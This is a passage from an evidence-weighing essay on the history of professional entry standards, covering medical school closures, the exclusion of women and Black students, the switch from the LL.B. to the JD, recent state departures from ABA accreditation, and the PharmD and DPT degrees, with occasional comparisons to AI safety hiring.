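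Later changes to midwifery rules have had much smaller effects on health. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found no evidence that requiring doctors to supervise nurse-midwives affected birth weight or injuries to babies. Kiser, using birth records from 1989 to 2021, found that home births rose by 20 to 30 percent when states licensed midwives who were not nurses, but found little evidence that this affected the health of mothers or babies. A first standard in an unregulated occupation seems to matter more than later adjustments, so the early laws are the closer precedent for AI safety.

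### Did closing medical schools save lives?

In *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*, Clay, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave every American county a score for its exposure to school closures between 1900 and 1930. The score depended on how far away the closed schools were, how many doctors they had been producing, and when they shut. A county near a large school that closed early would have lost many more future doctors than a distant county.

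Medical school closures within 300 miles reduced the number of doctors per head by 4 percent, even after doctors moved in from elsewhere and older ones put off retirement. Infant mortality nevertheless fell by 8 percent, and mortality among everyone else by 4 percent. Clay and colleagues suggest that the missing doctors had been so badly trained that patients were better off without them. Doctors had injured women in labour with forceps and infected them with unwashed hands, which makes this explanation more plausible.

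*Medical School Closures and Health Care Market Adjustment* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, explains more of the design. The researchers measured the supply of doctors at risk by each school's graduates in 1901–1904, before most of the closures, so that schools already shrinking because of the reforms would not distort the measure. They looked within 200 miles because about 90 percent of graduates settled that close to their school. In that version, the average county had 4.2 percent fewer infant deaths and 3 percent fewer deaths overall. Mortality fell in both versions, but the size of the fall seems to depend a good deal on how the researchers measured exposure.

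Both versions also assume that counties near closed schools would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest. If those counties were also cleaning up their water or milk faster, some of the resulting benefit would be wrongly attributed to the closures. General progress in medicine is less of a problem for this estimate than for Law and Kim's, because it reached counties on both sides of the comparison.

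Having fewer doctors does not usually reduce deaths. In *Physicians and the Production of Health*, Liebert and Mäder (2022) studied German municipalities between 1928 and 1936, when the expulsion of Jewish doctors from the statutory health insurance system changed the number of local doctors for reasons unrelated to skill. More doctors meant lower infant mortality and fewer deaths from common childhood diseases. The American and German findings are compatible if the American closures mostly removed bad doctors. A standard that also keeps out good doctors leads to more deaths, so it matters who lost the chance to practise.

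### The closure of Black medical schools

Seven medical schools for Black students were open around the time of Flexner's report in 1910. He recommended keeping only two, Howard in Washington and Meharry in Nashville, and the other five had closed by 1923. Most other medical schools excluded or severely limited Black students, so the closures left them few places to train. Until the 1960s, Black medical schools trained nearly all the African American doctors who qualified in the United States.

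It is uncertain how much of this Flexner caused. *The Xavier Ochsner College of Medicine*, an article about a new medical school, calls him the most influential factor in the decline of the Black schools. *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates* (Campbell, Corral and colleagues, 2020) also treats his report as a turning point, but describes schools that were already short of money, buildings and students. Enrolment at Black medical schools had started to fall by 1906, when medical schools were beginning to require four years of high school. Segregation had given Black applicants much less chance of meeting that requirement, although it applied to everyone.

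Campbell and colleagues estimated how many doctors the closed schools would have trained by 2019. They started each school at its historical average, about 3 to 11 graduates a year, and increased its class size by a fixed number each year, up to 100. They based that increase on the growth of Howard and Meharry since 1930 in a steady-growth model, and on the growth of Morehouse, a Black medical school in Georgia, since 1985 in a rapid-growth model. They also ran a more cautious scenario with only Leonard in North Carolina and West Tennessee in Memphis, the two schools that were still operating in 1912 and eventually closed.

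| Schools assumed to survive | Extra graduates by 2019, steady growth | Extra graduates by 2019, rapid growth | Extra Black graduates in 2019 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 27,773 | 35,315 | 355 (29% more) |
| Leonard and West Tennessee | 10,587 | 13,403 | 142 (11% more) |

The totals in the middle columns count all graduates. For the last column, Campbell and colleagues assumed that 71 percent of them would be African American, as at Howard, Meharry and Morehouse in 2019.

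These projections depend on the generous assumptions that poor schools would have found the money to meet rising standards and then expanded for a century, and that none of their students would otherwise have trained elsewhere. The steady model also raises the totals by giving each closed school the growth rate of Howard and Meharry combined, 0.9 graduates a year. Half that rate would give a five-school total of about 15,000 and about 15 percent more Black graduates in 2019, so the estimated loss would still be large.

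The closures cannot fully explain why so few American doctors were Black in the decades that followed. Other schools could have admitted more Black students but for a long time did not, and as late as 1968 only 2 percent of American medical students were Black. *The Disappearance of Black Men From Medicine* (Webb-Detiege, 2024) notes that Black men made up 2.7 percent of American doctors in 1940 and 2.6 percent in 2018.

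Flexner's defenders might reply that weak schools of any kind produced weak doctors, and Clay and colleagues' results give that some support. But donors spent heavily on improving favoured schools after 1910, and similar spending could have raised standards at Leonard or West Tennessee without ending the training of Black doctors there.

### How women lost ground

Women were 6 percent of American doctors in 1900, but 18 percent in Boston and 19 percent in Minneapolis. By 1940 the national figure was 4 percent. The number of women doctors rose by only about 300 over those forty years, while the profession grew by more than 30,000. To find out why, Moehling, Niemesh and Thomasson (2019) collected records on every American medical school from 1893 to 1940 in *Shut Down and Shut Out*.

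Women were shut out partly because the schools that taught them closed. Eight women's medical colleges enrolled 546 students in 1895, or 41 percent of all women studying medicine, and only one of the eight was still open after 1918. Mixed schools with many women were also more likely to close. Among schools operating in 1893–94, 78 percent of those where women made up at least a fifth of students had closed by 1920, compared with 58 percent of the others. The most likely reason is that they had less money, since schools with longer courses and larger enrolments were more likely to survive.

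Women also lost places at the schools that stayed open. Moehling and colleagues compared schools before and after they began to require two years of college with schools that had not yet done so. The requirement reduced women's share of enrolment by 2.1 percentage points from 5.7 percent, a fall of more than a third. Women's share of graduates fell by 2.7 points from 6.4 percent, and compulsory hospital internships reduced it further.

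The comparison assumes that, without the new rule, women's share would have moved in parallel at both groups of schools. But a school seeking prestige might have raised its entry requirements and turned women away at the same time, and the comparison would then overstate the effect of the college requirement. Moehling and colleagues could not test directly whether the women were less prepared than the men, but other data they examined suggest the women were not. If so, the schools were rejecting people who would have made good doctors.

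An earlier study by Law and Marks (2009) found that licensing laws had no effect on the chance that a woman worked as a doctor. Moehling and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies' findings to timing. Many schools adopted the new requirements before their states did, and by 1940 every school had adopted them, although several states still had not. A study that uses only the dates of the laws will miss much of what the schools had already done. Studies of quality, including Law and Kim's, could have the same problem, since doctors may have improved before the laws required higher standards.

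### Was medicine a cartel?

Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether these reforms protected patients or doctors' incomes. In *Income from Independent Professional Practice* (1945), Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets compared the earnings of doctors and dentists between 1929 and 1932. Doctors earned more, even after accounting for their longer training, and Friedman and Kuznets attributed the difference to licensing laws that the AMA had lobbied for.

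Reuben Kessel extended the argument in *Price Discrimination in Medicine* (1958). Doctors commonly charged rich patients more than poor ones for the same treatment, and the profession described this as charity. Kessel pointed out that in a competitive market another doctor would offer the rich patient a lower price. He thought organised medicine prevented this through its influence over hospitals. A doctor who cut prices or joined a prepaid health plan could lose his membership of the county medical society, and with it the ability to treat patients in a hospital.

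Kenneth Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) offered the main alternative explanation, that institutions such as licensing grew up because ordinary markets deal badly with uncertainty about the quality of care. A patient cannot try out an operation before buying it and often cannot tell afterwards whether the doctor did it well. The Supreme Court had defended licensing on similar grounds in *Dent v. West Virginia*.

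Law and Kim point out that fewer doctors and higher pay would fit either account, so the useful test is whether quality rose. The studies of midwives and school closures suggest that it did, which supports Arrow's account, at least on whether some standard was worth having.

The pattern of licensing across occupations gives him some further support. Law and Kim studied eleven occupations between 1880 and 1930 and found that licensing slowed growth in only four: doctors, dentists, veterinarians and architects. The first three mostly sold directly to people who could not judge the work and might be badly harmed by a mistake. Engineers mostly worked for firms that could assess them, and licensing did not noticeably restrict their numbers. Law and Kim acknowledge that architects do not fit the pattern.

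Law and Kim used the same survey data as Friedman and Kuznets and found in 2004 that stricter licensing rules did not significantly raise doctors' earnings. This is a weak test of the cartel account. It relied on differences in the rules over only four years, and a new rule affects only new doctors, who are a small part of the profession at first. Doctors can also move between states, so restrictions in many states could make doctors scarce everywhere and raise incomes in strict and lenient states alike. A comparison between states would miss this. The finding may also have changed by the 2005 version, which Moehling and colleagues cite as showing that licensing raised doctors' incomes relative to other occupations.

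Admissions figures are just as hard to interpret. Between 1926 and 1941, medical schools accepted about 60 percent of applicants, and about 96 percent of candidates passed the licensing examinations. Dental schools accepted over 83 percent of applicants in 1941. Medical schools may have been limiting places to keep the profession small, or rejecting people who would have struggled to qualify. Law and Kim prefer the second explanation, but the figures are consistent with both.

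The cartel account is most convincing about how the profession behaved once it had control. Arrow's argument from patients' ignorance may justify a test of competence, but it does not justify turning away capable women or explain why a medical society should punish a qualified doctor for joining a prepaid plan. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the AMA's antitrust conviction for obstructing one such plan, the Group Health Association in Washington.

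Law and Kim also found evidence of both motives in the timing of the laws. More urban states, where patients were less likely to know a doctor's reputation, licensed doctors earlier. So did states with more doctors per head to lobby for a law. Law and Kim quote a story in which a trade's spokesman told a governor that his group wanted a licence partly to protect the public and partly to create a monopoly.

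Friedman later argued that voluntary certification would be enough. Flexner's published assessments are a rough test of how far information alone can change patients' choices. *Reporting versus Reputation* (Andrews, 2022) found that the main obstacles to such ratings having an effect were patients' existing beliefs and doctors' established reputations. A certificate might therefore have worked slowly. But the new education requirements also did little about doctors already in practice, so the licence was not much better on this point.

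### From surplus to shortage

The medical profession still largely regulates itself, as Capretta (2020) argues in *Promoting a More Adaptable Physician Pipeline*. Forecasts of how many doctors the country would need became an important part of the argument over how many there should be.

In 1980 a federal advisory committee, GMENAC, predicted a large surplus of doctors and recommended limiting the number of medical school graduates. A moratorium on new medical schools followed, lasting from 1980 to 2005 according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. In 1997 the AMA, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) and other medical bodies issued a joint statement that also predicted a surplus. By 2024 the AAMC was projecting a shortage of between 13,500 and 86,000 doctors by 2036.

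The range is wide because such forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about when doctors will retire, how many hours they will work, and how much of their work nurses and other staff can do. An organisation that trains doctors also has an interest in forecasts that call for more training places. But the earlier mistake was serious, because a new doctor needs at least seven years of medical school and residency, and a country that has stopped building medical schools cannot quickly start training more doctors.

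Several states have started to relax one of the most expensive entry requirements. Doctors who trained and practised abroad have normally had to repeat residency in the United States, which means at least three years on a trainee's pay, if a hospital offers them a place. A 2023 Tennessee law lets qualified foreign-trained doctors work under a provisional licence for two years at an institution with an accredited residency programme, and then receive a full licence. Florida and Virginia passed their own versions in 2024, and Texas in 2025.

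These laws typically keep the examinations and add a period of supervised or restricted practice, but spare doctors from repeating training they have already done. Even so, a state licence may not be enough to get a job. Hospitals and insurers often want certification from a specialty board, and the boards normally require an accredited American or Canadian residency. As in the 1910s, private bodies can keep a requirement in force after the state has dropped it.

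As of 2026, the new routes are too recent to show how patients fare. Researchers will eventually be able to test the residency rule better than Friedman or Arrow could, by comparing foreign-trained doctors who repeated residency with similar doctors who did not. If the two groups' patients do equally well, the repeated residency was mostly a barrier to entry. The comparison will need care because participating hospitals will probably hire the strongest candidates first.

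## Why was the JD accepted so slowly, and did it raise standards?

American lawyers raised the standard for entering their profession before they renamed their degree. Between the 1890s and the 1950s, bar examinations, longer schooling and the American Bar Association's approval of law schools changed who could become a lawyer. For most of that time the usual law degree was still a Bachelor of Laws (LL.B.). Most schools replaced it with the Juris Doctor (JD) only between 1964 and 1969, and the new title gave its holders no additional rights.

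### Sixty years of the LL.B.

Harvard first awarded the LL.B. in 1820 as an undergraduate degree, and the name suited students who could enter law school straight from high school. The name began to fit less well after 1870, when Christopher Langdell changed how Harvard taught law. According to Daily's *Embracing New (and Old) Ideas*, the new method came with a three-year course, written examinations, full-time professors and a bachelor's degree as a condition of admission. Other schools took decades to copy all of this. At those that did, students spent seven years at university and left with two bachelor's degrees.

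The University of Chicago avoided this oddity by requiring a college degree for admission to its law school, which opened in 1902 and awarded its first JDs in 1903. Fryson (2023), in *Decoding the Legal Doctorate*, counts it among only five law schools that then required a college degree. In 1906 a committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) recommended the JD for law graduates who already held a degree in arts or sciences. Few law students at the time had such a degree, so at most schools a doctorate would have overstated the students' education.

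Harvard's law faculty proposed a doctorate in 1902, but the university refused. Marquette Law School's *Why the Law Degree Is Called a J.D. and Not an LL.B* gives a practical reason for keeping the name LL.B. Harvard was investing in advanced law degrees, a master's (LL.M.) and a research doctorate (S.J.D.), and a master's makes little sense after a doctorate. Other schools tended to imitate Harvard.

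Students did not press for the change either, because the title did not help their careers. Marquette, in Milwaukee, offered both degrees from 1926 to 1943, and each normally took three years. The JD required an earlier college degree, an average of 88 in law courses instead of 77, and a thesis. Wisconsin's bar admission rules treated the two degrees alike, and law firms apparently did too. Marquette awarded fewer than 40 JDs in that time. The same thing had happened at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1780s, when hardly anyone took the harder of its two medical degrees.

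In 1961, 15 ABA-approved schools still offered both the LL.B. and the JD. Most were in the Midwest, where Chicago's example had the most influence. At 13 of the 15, more graduates took the LL.B.

### Why most schools switched in the 1960s

By the early 1960s nearly all law students were college graduates. In 1964 the ABA's section on legal education recommended that approved schools award the JD as the first law degree. It argued that the mixture of degree names confused the public and that "doctor" described the graduates' academic work more accurately.

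Law school deans also cared how the rest of the university saw their schools. Lombard's *LL.B. to J.D. and the Professional Degree in Architecture* reviewed the debate for architects considering a similar change. John Hervey, dean of law at Oklahoma City University, argued that the LL.B. made other departments think less of law schools. He expected the JD to persuade university presidents to give law schools the same standing as medical schools.

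Opponents of the JD thought the weaker schools were using it to gain prestige without improving. Charles Alan Wright of the University of Texas complained that the JD "has had its greatest success among the weakest law schools". George Smith, an assistant dean at Buffalo, wrote of schools seeking "instant status". He wanted them to hire more full-time teachers, improve their libraries and make admissions stricter instead. He also wanted to phase out part-time evening schools.

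The order in which schools changed fits Wright's complaint fairly well. When 65 schools had adopted the JD, in whole or in part, Time's *Law Schools* listed Harvard, Yale and Columbia as holdouts. New York University's dean suspected some "reverse snobbery" at the leading schools. A Harvard law degree impressed employers whatever it was called, but a graduate with an LL.B. from a little-known school could look less qualified than one with a JD from a similar school. Each school that switched therefore made the LL.B. less attractive at the schools that had not. Nearly half had switched by 1967. Harvard switched in 1969 and Yale, among the last, in 1971.

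Most schools also let former students exchange an LL.B. diploma for a JD. These graduates did no further study, which is good evidence that the change was in name. Some schools did check for an earlier college degree. Ken Baumgartner, a lawyer who commented on Marquette's account, recalled that he entered law school at the University of North Carolina after three years of college and graduated in 1963. In 1969 the dean told him that he could not have a JD, although he had completed the same law course as his classmates. He practised for almost 40 years with his LL.B.

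Lawyers have never agreed on whether the degree entitles them to be called "doctor". In 1938 an ABA ethics opinion told lawyers to leave all degrees off their letterheads, since a degree there "can have no purpose other than to advertise". A 1969 opinion allowed "doctor" in academic settings, in reputable directories of lawyers and in dealings with foreign lawyers who used the title. It refused wider professional use until every new lawyer held a JD, because the title would set JD holders apart from colleagues with a different first law degree. Fryson, a retired lawyer, argues that this objection no longer applies because the JD is now universal, but most American lawyers still don't use the title. When a judge's assistant called Fryson "doctor" at a meeting, another attorney asked him "snidely" whether he had a second doctorate.

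### What raised the entry standard

Most nineteenth-century lawyers trained as apprentices in a law office. A judge or a few local lawyers then questioned them, often briefly. States gradually replaced these interviews with written examinations under a central board, as New York did in 1894. Candidates could take these examinations without having attended law school, and in 1921 no state required a law degree.

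That year the ABA had to choose between two opposite plans for legal education. In 1913 it had asked the Carnegie Foundation to study law schools, hoping for something like Flexner's report on medical schools. The Foundation gave the work to Alfred Reed, who was not a lawyer. Reed's *Training for the Public Profession of the Law* (1921) argued that lawyers already did very different work for different clients, and that states should openly recognise more than one kind of lawyer, with different training for each. It did not recommend closing the cheaper schools. Because lawyers played such a large part in American government, Reed also thought that people who worked for a living should be able to become lawyers, which in practice meant keeping evening schools.

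The other plan came from an ABA committee under Elihu Root, a former Secretary of State. It wanted a single standard for everyone:

- at least two years of college before law school
- three years of full-time law study, or a longer part-time course
- an adequate library and enough full-time teachers
- a public examination after graduation, so that a diploma alone would not admit anyone to practice

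The ABA adopted Root's plan and began publishing a list of schools that met it. The first list, in 1923, had 40 schools, though according to Daily the country already had 143 law schools in 1920.

As with the American Medical Association's grades, the list had no legal force until states adopted it. This took much longer in law than in medicine. State medical boards began turning away graduates of badly rated schools within about ten years. Most states did not require any law degree until the 1950s, according to vLex's *Juris Doctor*, which says the states wanted both to raise standards and to limit the number of lawyers. Wisconsin accepted three years of study in or outside a law school until 1940. Texas did not make the ABA's council its sole accreditor until 1983.

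Cost and politics probably contributed to the delay. A law school could teach acceptably with a room, some books and a few practising lawyers, so a cheap law school did not look plainly inadequate in the way a medical school without a laboratory did. Evening schools also had graduates in state legislatures who were ready to defend them.

### The two timelines compared

| Period | Name of the degree | Requirements for new lawyers |
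|---|---|---|
| 1870–1900 | LL.B. | Apprenticeship is usual; written examinations spread; Harvard lengthens its course |
| 1902–1906 | Chicago adopts the JD and an ABA committee recommends it | No state requires a law degree |
| 1921–1923 | Nearly all schools keep the LL.B. | The ABA adopts Root's standard and approves 40 schools |
| 1926–1950s | Some schools offer both, but most students take the LL.B. | State after state begins to require a law degree |
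| 1964–1971 | Almost all schools adopt the JD | No comparable change |

The dates support the claim that the JD recognized a rise in standards that had already happened. Most states had required a law degree for at least five years when the ABA recommended the JD in 1964, and law school took three years before and after the recommendation. If the title itself had raised standards, Marquette's two kinds of graduate should have had different rights or prospects, but apparently they did not.

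At some schools, though, the JD title may have raised the amount of schooling a little. In the 1950s and 1960s, these schools reserved the JD for students who had finished college and gave everyone else an LL.B., apparently to encourage students to complete their first degrees. That incentive disappeared once every graduate received a JD.

Lombard views the change more favourably. She concedes that no study compared the profession's status before and after it, but thinks most of the supporters' predictions came true. She points to lawyers' high salaries and the rise in women's share of law students, from 4 percent in 1967 to 43 percent in 1995. But women's share of medical students also rose steeply in those decades, and medicine did not rename its degree, so the JD is unlikely to have caused the rise in law schools.

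It is much harder to say whether the real entry standard made lawyers better. The dates show that new lawyers had more schooling, but not that clients got better advice. Deaths caused by bad midwives and doctors appeared in death records, which economists could compare across states. But a badly drafted will may cause no trouble for thirty years, and a client who loses a case seldom knows whether a better lawyer would have won it.

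### Who lost

The evening law schools had the most to lose from Root's standard. They taught people with daytime jobs, many of them immigrants or immigrants' children, and relied on practising lawyers as part-time teachers. Requiring two years of college put law out of reach for many of these students, and requiring a library and full-time staff raised the fees for the rest. But the standard allowed part-time study, so an evening school with enough money could comply. Suffolk Law School in Boston opened as an evening school in 1906. Its founder fought the ABA for years, but the school gained ABA approval in 1953.

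Some supporters of the standard wanted this result. Jerold Auerbach's *Unequal Justice* (1976) documents how leading lawyers complained about Jewish and other immigrants entering the profession and hoped that college requirements would keep them out. The ABA was also a poor judge of what Black applicants needed. After discovering in 1912 that it had admitted three Black lawyers as members, it began asking membership applicants their race, and it dropped its effective colour bar only in 1943.

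Howard University's law school in Washington trained many of the country's Black lawyers. Under Charles Hamilton Houston, it closed its evening programme in 1930 to meet the ABA's standards, and the ABA approved the school in 1931. Its full-time course then produced some of the most important civil rights lawyers of the century, including Thurgood Marshall. But Black people in Washington who needed to work during the day could no longer study law at Howard. The problem was worse in the South, where the approved state law schools refused Black students. A rule requiring a degree from an approved school therefore came close to excluding Black people from the profession there, even if it did not mention race.

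These losses are hard to measure because the Depression was also closing schools and keeping people out of college while states tightened their rules. Medicine's new college requirement shut out women who seem to have been no less prepared than the men, which is a reason not to assume that people excluded by higher entry standards were incompetent.

### The 1995 antitrust case

By the 1990s, law professors arguably had the most to gain from ABA approval. In June 1995 the Justice Department sued the ABA, alleging that law school staff had captured the accreditation process and used it to improve their own pay and conditions. The ABA collected data on professors' salaries and put pressure on schools that paid less than their competitors. It also refused to approve for-profit schools and barred approved schools from accepting transfer credits from unapproved ones, even those accredited by a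 state.

The ABA settled without a trial. A court order in 1996 banned these practices for ten years and limited legal educators to half of the seats on the main accrediting bodies. In 2006 the ABA acknowledged that it had broken parts of the order and paid $185,000 towards the government's costs.

A private antitrust challenge from the Massachusetts School of Law, which the ABA had refused to approve, failed in the same decade. Wendel (2026) explains in *Why All the Controversy Over ABA Accreditation of Law Schools?* that the harm came from state courts' decision to require ABA approval, and that antitrust law generally does not punish a private body for government action. An accreditor could therefore set a standard that happened to protect its own members and leave a state to enforce it.

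The case partly supports the protection hypothesis, but the benefit seems to have come more through costs than through scarcity. Medical reform closed more than half of the country's medical schools, while the number of ABA-approved law schools rose from 40 in 1923 to 203 by 2017. About 40,000 people graduated from law school in 2015, and Daily estimates that between 11 and 26 percent of them did not find full-time work for which a law degree was necessary or even useful. The median salary of those with jobs was $64,800, and average debt was over $140,000. A cartel of lawyers trying to limit competition is unlikely to have allowed so many new schools and graduates. Root's standard had encouraged well-paid professors and expensive libraries from the start, and these are easier to explain as serving the schools' interests.

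### The retreat from ABA approval

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on accreditation that singled out the ABA's council on legal education, the only federally recognised accreditor of JD programmes. The order did not itself end that recognition, but it called the council's Standard 206 unlawful after the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions. The standard required schools to show "by concrete action" a commitment to diversity. The council had already suspended it, and in September 2026 voted 10 to 6 to repeal it, according to *Tennessee Looks Beyond ABA for Law School Accreditation* (Moody, 2026).

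The dispute remains unresolved after the repeal. Education Department staff had recommended in August against renewing the council's recognition, accusing it of more than two dozen violations of federal requirements. The department's advisory committee debated for hours in September but made no recommendation. A final decision is due by 23 December 2026.

If the ABA's council lost federal recognition as an accreditor, students would be affected before lawyers. *ABA Accreditation Decision Could Hurt Student Veterans* (Blake, 2026) explains that federal law lets veterans use their education benefits at a law school only if a federally recognised accreditor has approved the school, so no law school would qualify without the council. State courts decide for themselves whose graduates may take the bar examination, and several have stopped relying on the ABA alone.

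Texas acted first, on 6 January 2026, when its supreme court replaced the words "American Bar Association" with "Supreme Court" in the definition of an approved law school. The practical effect was slight, because the court's first list consisted of the ten Texas schools and 188 others that the ABA had already approved (University of Houston Law Center, 2026). The order matters more because, under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Final Approval of Amendments to Rule 1* (2026), a listed school has to keep meeting only four of the ABA's standards or parts of them. These cover graduates' success in the bar examination, students' previous education, the use of an admission test, and the publication of accurate information for applicants. Listed schools no longer have to follow the ABA's rules on faculty and libraries. The court thus kept a measure of results and dropped most of the requirements about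 how schools teach, where the Justice Department had found the self-interest in 1995.

Other states have made more limited changes:

- Florida created room for additional accreditors, but its Florida Supreme Court stressed that graduates of ABA-approved schools remain eligible for the examination.
- Alabama now admits graduates of five Alabama law schools to its examination without requiring ABA approval, and out-of-state graduates can qualify too, according to Marino Legal CLE's *Alabama Removes ABA Accreditation from Bar Exam Requirement* (2026).
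- Tennessee changed "ABA-accredited" to "accredited by an Approved Accreditor" in October. The ABA's council is still one, and the court may add others, including other states' supreme courts.
- Ohio has also loosened its requirement, and Arizona has approved its first law school without ABA accreditation. Law360's *Arizona Court Approves State's First Non-ABA Law School* reports that the Arizona court wanted more lawyers per head and cheaper legal education.

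The Federal Trade Commission supported the changes in Texas and Florida on competition grounds. It argued that practising lawyers dominate the ABA and gain from having fewer competitors, while law school staff dominate its accrediting arm and gain from keeping out cheaper schools. The evidence for the claim about law school staff is stronger. Wendel thinks competition was never the main issue and that conservatives really objected to the diversity standard. He is probably right about the politics, but a politically motivated reform might still lower the cost of legal education. Midwife licences saved lives even though the doctors who wanted them had their own reasons.

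A state that leaves the ABA system gives up a shared standard. A JD from an approved school lets its holder take the bar examination in any state, while a degree from a school that only Arizona recognises may be of little use elsewhere. The Texas court said it wanted to keep degrees portable and might later rely on another multi-state accreditor if a suitable one appears. It may not need one, because voters replaced four of the court's Republican justices with Democrats in November 2026, and the incoming chief justice, Maggie Ellis, wants to revisit the break with the ABA (Hill, 2026, *Texas' chief justice-elect wants to bring back ABA accreditation*).

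The council has begun to lower its own requirements. In November 2026 it voted to let schools use more part-time teachers for first-year classes, to cut the hours that students must attend in person, and to make it easier to admit people without a bachelor's degree who show an aptitude for law (Hill, 2026, *ABA Legal Ed council votes to loosen faculty, course requirements*). These changes undo parts of Root's standard. The last one also weakens the original case for the JD, which was that law graduates deserved a doctorate because they already had a degree.

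### Licences without a bar examination

Some states are questioning the examination as well as the school. Wisconsin admits graduates of its own law schools without an examination, under a rule called the diploma privilege. It extended the privilege to the University of Wisconsin in 1870 and to Marquette in 1933. Root's committee disliked such arrangements because they left the school to judge its own students.

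Some newer routes replace the bar examination with supervised work. Since 2024, Oregon has let law graduates complete 675 hours of practice under an experienced lawyer and submit samples of their work, which the state's examiners grade. *Pathways to Restoring the Job Market for Lawyers* (Downs, 2026) reports that Washington's supreme court adopted three additional routes in March 2024. One is an apprenticeship after law school, and another is practical work during it. The third is for people who learn law in an office under Washington's long-standing clerk programme, who therefore need neither a JD nor the bar examination. Utah's bar also lists an "Alternate Path" for applicants.

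Supporters of these routes argue that the bar examination tests the wrong things. *Practice-Ready Licensing* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, 2024) argues that American bar examinations fail to protect the public as a licensing system should. A timed exam on many areas of law shows little about whether someone can interview a client or negotiate. Supervised work shows more, but a supervisor may judge an employee too generously. Applicants also first have to find a lawyer willing to take them on, which would favour people with connections, much as referrals do in AI safety hiring.

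There is little evidence on the bar exam itself. In *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (2021), Kyle Rozema studied four states that abolished the diploma privilege in the 1980s and began requiring all new lawyers to take the exam. He compared how often lawyers from before and after the change were publicly disciplined for misconduct. The two groups differed little in the first ten years of their careers. After that, lawyers who had taken the exam were disciplined somewhat less often, and the gap was larger, though still modest, after twenty years. Public discipline is a crude measure because it mostly catches lawyers who steal from clients or neglect their cases and misses those who give bad advice.

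## Did newer doctorates in pharmacy, physical therapy and nursing raise standards?

Law schools replaced the LL.B. with the JD without lengthening the course, so the switch could not show whether more schooling makes better practitioners. Pharmacy, physical therapy and advanced nursing offer a better test. Each introduced a longer professional doctorate when newcomers already needed an accredited degree and a state licence, so the degree was the main thing that changed. The longer degrees clearly cost students more, but there is so far little evidence that patients benefited.

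| | Pharmacist | Physical therapist | Nurse practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier degree | Five-year bachelor's | Bachelor's, later a master's | Master's |
| New degree | Doctor of Pharmacy (PharmD), at least six years | Doctor of Physical Therapy (DPT), usually three years after a bachelor's | Doctor of Nursing Practice (DNP), usually three or four years after a bachelor's |
| Who wanted the change | The accreditor, which required it | The accreditor, which required it | An association of nursing colleges, which recommended it |
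| Date | New students from about 2000 | Accredited programmes from the end of 2015 | Target of 2015, missed |
| Extra time | About one year | Up to a year more than the master's | One or two years |
| Must newcomers have it? | Yes | Yes | No |

In one respect, these doctorates are harder to study than the early medical laws. A national accreditor's decision affects every state at once, so researchers cannot compare affected states with unaffected ones. They would have to compare schools that adopted the doctorate early with schools that adopted it late, or older practitioners with younger ones, who also have less experience.

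### Pharmacy

Until the 1990s most American pharmacists qualified with a bachelor's degree, although the University of Southern California had offered a PharmD since 1950. In 1997 the body now called the Accreditation Council for Pharmacy Education adopted standards that only PharmD programmes could meet, and the last bachelor's students graduated around 2005. Because state boards require a degree from an accredited school, this private accreditor raised the legal entry standard nationwide without a vote in any legislature, much as the American Medical Association had done by grading medical schools. Pharmacists who already had licences kept them.

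Supporters of the PharmD argued that pharmacists had once mainly prepared and dispensed drugs but now increasingly advised doctors and patients on which drugs to use. The longer course gave students more time in hospitals and clinics.

But the states did not reserve the new work for people with the new degree. By 2009 every state allowed pharmacists to give vaccines, usually after a course of about 20 hours that was also open to pharmacists with a bachelor's degree.

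The PharmD also did not ensure that graduates could pass the licensing examination after six years of study. The number of US pharmacy schools grew from about 80 in 2000 to more than 140 two decades later, and many struggled to fill their places once applications fell. The share of graduates who passed the examination at the first attempt fell from about 95 percent in 2014 to less than 80 percent in 2023. A new version of the examination in 2016 probably explains part of the drop, and the pandemic disrupted teaching.

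Pharmacists probably didn't want the PharmD in order to limit competition, since they welcomed 60 new schools. As in law, the schools had more to gain, because every student now had to pay for another year. Graduates who borrowed owed around $170,000 on average in the early 2020s, though they would have had to borrow most of that for a five-year degree too.

Women's share of pharmacists did not fall the way their share of doctors had after 1910. In *A Most Egalitarian Profession* (2016), the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found that pharmacy had become a well-paid occupation with a female majority and a small pay gap between men and women. They attributed this to new technology and the move of jobs from independent shops to chains and hospitals, which made it easier for one pharmacist to stand in for another. Women's share had been rising long before the PharmD became compulsory,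 so the degree deserves little credit for the rise, but it evidently did not stop it. This does not show how the degree affected poorer students, who may find an extra year's tuition harder to pay.

### Physical therapy

The accreditor for physical therapy stopped recognising bachelor's programmes in 2002, and from the end of 2015 it required every programme to award the DPT. *Predictors of research productivity among physical therapy programs in the United States* gives the usual justification, that patients can now go to a physical therapist without seeing a doctor first. A therapist who sees patients directly has to recognise when back pain is a sign of cancer or a fracture, and that might well take more training.

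The dates fit this argument poorly. Nebraska had allowed direct access since 1957, and every state allowed some form of it by early 2015, before the DPT became compulsory. Most states gave this right to all licensed therapists, whatever their degree. Virginia's law favoured therapists with a DPT, but others could qualify by getting a certificate.

The cost is better documented. *Impacts of educational debt on physical therapist employment trends* estimates that therapists with a DPT had $63,380 more educational debt than those with a bachelor's degree, after adjusting for inflation and age. Some of that gap may not be due to the degree, because almost all therapists with a bachelor's degree trained decades ago, when universities charged less even in real terms, and adjusting for age cannot fully separate the effects of degree and period. But the debt figure also leaves out the pay that DPT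 students lose by spending up to three more years in education.

Therapists cannot easily recover the cost of a doctor of physical therapy degree (DPT) by charging more, because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays the same rate for a session whichever degree the therapist holds. The accreditor's other rules add to schools' costs. At least half of a programme's core faculty must hold an academic doctorate beyond the DPT, so a school cannot rely entirely on experienced clinicians whose only doctorate is the DPT.

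Outside the United States, physiotherapists usually train for four years and receive a bachelor's degree, according to *Impactful educational transitions*, a discussion of whether South Africa should change its system. The DPT fits the definition of credential inflation fairly well, because the required degree rose twice while older therapists with lower degrees kept doing the same job under the same licence. Evidence that DPT graduates' patients recover faster or have fewer missed diagnoses would change that conclusion. The profession made the degree compulsory mainly because of an argument about what therapists ought to know.

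### Why nursing missed its target

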